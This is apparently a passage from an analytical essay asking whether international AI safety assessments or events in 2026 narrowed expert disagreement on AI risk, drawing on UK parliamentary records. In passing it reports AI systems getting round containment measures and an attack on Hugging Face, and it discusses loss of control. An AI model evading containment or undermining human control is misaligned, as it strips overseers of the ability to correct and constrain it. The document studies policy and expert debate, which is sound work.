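Yann LeCun has not changed his position in a way that would narrow the split. In October 2024 he dismissed the idea that AI would threaten humanity. In September 2026 he called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*. The two remarks are about different questions, and someone could agree with the second and still worry a good deal about whatever technology comes after language models. LeCun may no longer think the fear is nonsense, but he has not said so.

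Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the claims made for language models, was also still dissenting in September. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, he disputed that it was artificial general intelligence, according to *AGI has arrived*, an article in the Spanish newspaper Expansión. His objection doesn't show how dangerous he thinks the model's successors could be.

Politicians already knew about this disagreement. In January 2026 a member of the House of Lords told colleagues that Hinton thinks superintelligence is close, that LeCun is in a minority who think it is a long way off, and that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind are somewhere in between (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI Debate*, 2026). The peer then opposed a moratorium on superintelligence, arguing that nobody could enforce one. That objection would apply equally if every scientist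 agreed with Hinton.

### The split in British official texts

A government can leave out an assessment's account of disagreement when it describes the findings, as Britain's did in 2025. Computer Weekly had headlined its article on the interim edition *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety*. Eight months later Kyle (2025), then Britain's technology secretary, sent the first full edition to the chair of the House of Commons science committee with a letter calling it "significant progress made towards an international consensus" on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI. The letter did not mention disagreement. It may have given official standing to a consensus that the contributors had not claimed, since they had written on an opening page that they disagreed on major questions.

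The closest match to the definition is a briefing that House of Lords Library staff wrote for a debate in January 2026. They relied largely on the 2025 Safety Report to explain loss of control. They restated the disagreement among experts over "when, if ever" AI systems that actively undermine human control will become a significant risk, and cited the report's point that this uncertainty makes policy difficult. The staff presented the disagreement as settled fact but did not use it to justify anything. They listed what other organisations wanted, from mandatory testing to a ban on superintelligence, and left the choice to the peers.

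The same briefing also reported agreement that AI systems could not currently undermine human control, citing the January 2025 edition and the October 2025 Key Update. A briefing can make an outdated agreement official as easily as it can a disagreement. A peer who reread that line in August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, would have needed to know how old it was.

Ministers have come closer to using the split as a reason to act. Asked for the government's view of the risks of superintelligent AI, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a junior minister, replied that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty", but that the possibility "must be taken seriously" (written answer, reprinted by Parallel Parliament). She then described the AI Security Institute's job of building an evidence base. Her answer treats the debate among experts as a reason to collect evidence, which is a form of action.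 But she named no assessment, and she could have learned from the news that experts disagree.

She took a similar line on 29 January 2026, when Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked about plans for an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. *Superintelligent AI* (Parallel Parliament, 2026) records her saying that "we cannot be sure" how AI will develop over the next five, ten or 20 years, and that the government needed foresight based on evidence. She promised no law. She closed by arguing that Britain would be safest if it became a leader in building and using AI, an aim that gives the government a reason to refuse a moratorium whatever scientists think. *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* (Hersey, 2026) reports this argument as her reason for dismissing the call.

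Another written answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the rule behind these replies. The government says that "many experts" take loss of control seriously, and that it will legislate, based on evidence, where serious gaps make it necessary. That is sensible for an ordinary risk, but it amounts to a decision to wait when the evidence for a risk arrives late. A minister could defend waiting by citing the Safety Report's account of the evidence dilemma, though nobody in government seems to have done so explicitly.

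The history of the promised law also suggests that the assessments didn't cause its delay. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. In March 2025 a minister said the government was still refining its proposals. By June, according to a newspaper report that the Lords Library cites, ministers had dropped a short bill in favour of a broader one. In December the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said she was thinking more about specific areas than about one big bill. None of these explanations involves a split among scientists.

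The only politician who clearly used the Safety Report to press for action, a peer, ignored its disagreements. On the day the 2026 edition came out, the peer told the House of Lords that a key finding was that capabilities were improving faster than anticipated, and asked whether it was time for the technology department to set up a commission (Westminster Brief).

No British text fully makes the split official. The Lords Library took its account of the disagreement from an assessment but made no decisions, and Lloyd, who did make decisions, gave no particular source for the disagreement. Governments elsewhere may have used an assessment's account of the disagreement in making decisions.

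### Assessments or events

The split has narrowed somewhat, mostly towards smaller questions. The claim that the assessments caused this, rather than the incidents and capability gains of 2026, would require four premises.

1. Scientists who disagreed have come closer in at least one of the three ways.
2. They did so after writing or reading an assessment.
3. The assessment gave them something they would not otherwise have got from the original studies, company data or the news.
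4. Comparable scientists who had nothing to do with the assessments came less close.

There is decent evidence for the first premise on smaller questions, but little on positions. The evidence for shared terms is mixed. Narayanan, Kapoor and the forecasters agreed on a meaning of strong AGI, and said that different uses of the phrase had caused a lot of confusion. In a 2025 report for the British government, the research organisation RAND advised governments to set a clear shared definition of loss of control, but the Safety Report and the UN Panel still use different ones.

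The order of events gives the second premise only weak support. Kapoor helped to write the January 2025 edition and Narayanan advised on it. Three months later they published the best-known statement of the sceptical case, so taking part had not changed their minds. They found common ground with the forecasters later that year, after the full edition and the first Key Update, but also after the workshop where the group says the discussion began. And the median estimate of extinction risk among surveyed AI researchers had doubled by December 2024, before any full edition came out.

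The case for the assessments mostly fails at the third premise. The common-ground text mentions none of them. In the main text of the September paper, Chan and colleagues cite the Safety Report three times, each time for the risks that an intelligence explosion would make worse and never for the claim that one is possible. That claim rests on measurements from inside the companies, such as Anthropic's estimate that the share of its research that AI did with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. They cite OpenAI and the independent investigation for the attack on Hugging Face, not the UN Panel's brief, which had come out a week earlier. The argument would survive without the references to the Safety Report, but there would be little reason to publish it in September 2026 without the company data and the attack.

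The Safety Report was also poorly suited to changing experts' minds, as Bommasani, one of its writers, admits. He argues that its main purpose should remain gathering evidence, because that already takes a team of over a hundred people many months. He thinks it could report agreements that scientists reach elsewhere, as the sceptics and the forecasters did when they found their common ground at a workshop.

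The facts don't fit very well with the idea that the assessments made the common-ground text easier to write. The sceptics' partners in that text were three forecasters and Carlini, none of whom appears among the contributors to the 2026 edition. The idea is still plausible, because Narayanan and Kapoor contributed to two full editions alongside people who fear catastrophe, and people who have argued over drafts may find it easier to write together later. A defender of the assessments could add that this kind of influence is seldom cited.

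There is almost no evidence on the fourth premise. LeCun stayed out of the Safety Report and has not moved closer to the other side, which fits the premise, but he calls the whole fear nonsense, so he was unlikely to join or to change his mind anyway. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen also stayed out, yet they moved slightly towards the sceptics in 2025.

A proper test would need a comparison group. Suppose the gap between worried and sceptical experts was 20 percentage points in January 2025, both among contributors to the Safety Report and among similar researchers who had never worked on it. If by late 2026 it had fallen to 12 points among the contributors and 13 among the others, events would account for seven of the eight points and the Safety Report for at most one. If it had instead stayed at 20 among the others, the Safety Report would account for most of the drop among the contributors,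 because both groups lived through the same events.

The explanation from events has better support, though it too lacks a comparison group. Scientists and politicians name events as their reasons, and the forecasters cited events when they pushed back their dates. The House of Commons science committee wrote to the government about AI systems getting round containment measures, and asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient "in light of this incident" (House of Commons). According to a comment on the forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan has said he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. He and Kapoor have also written that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Both would be developments in AI rather than results of an assessment.
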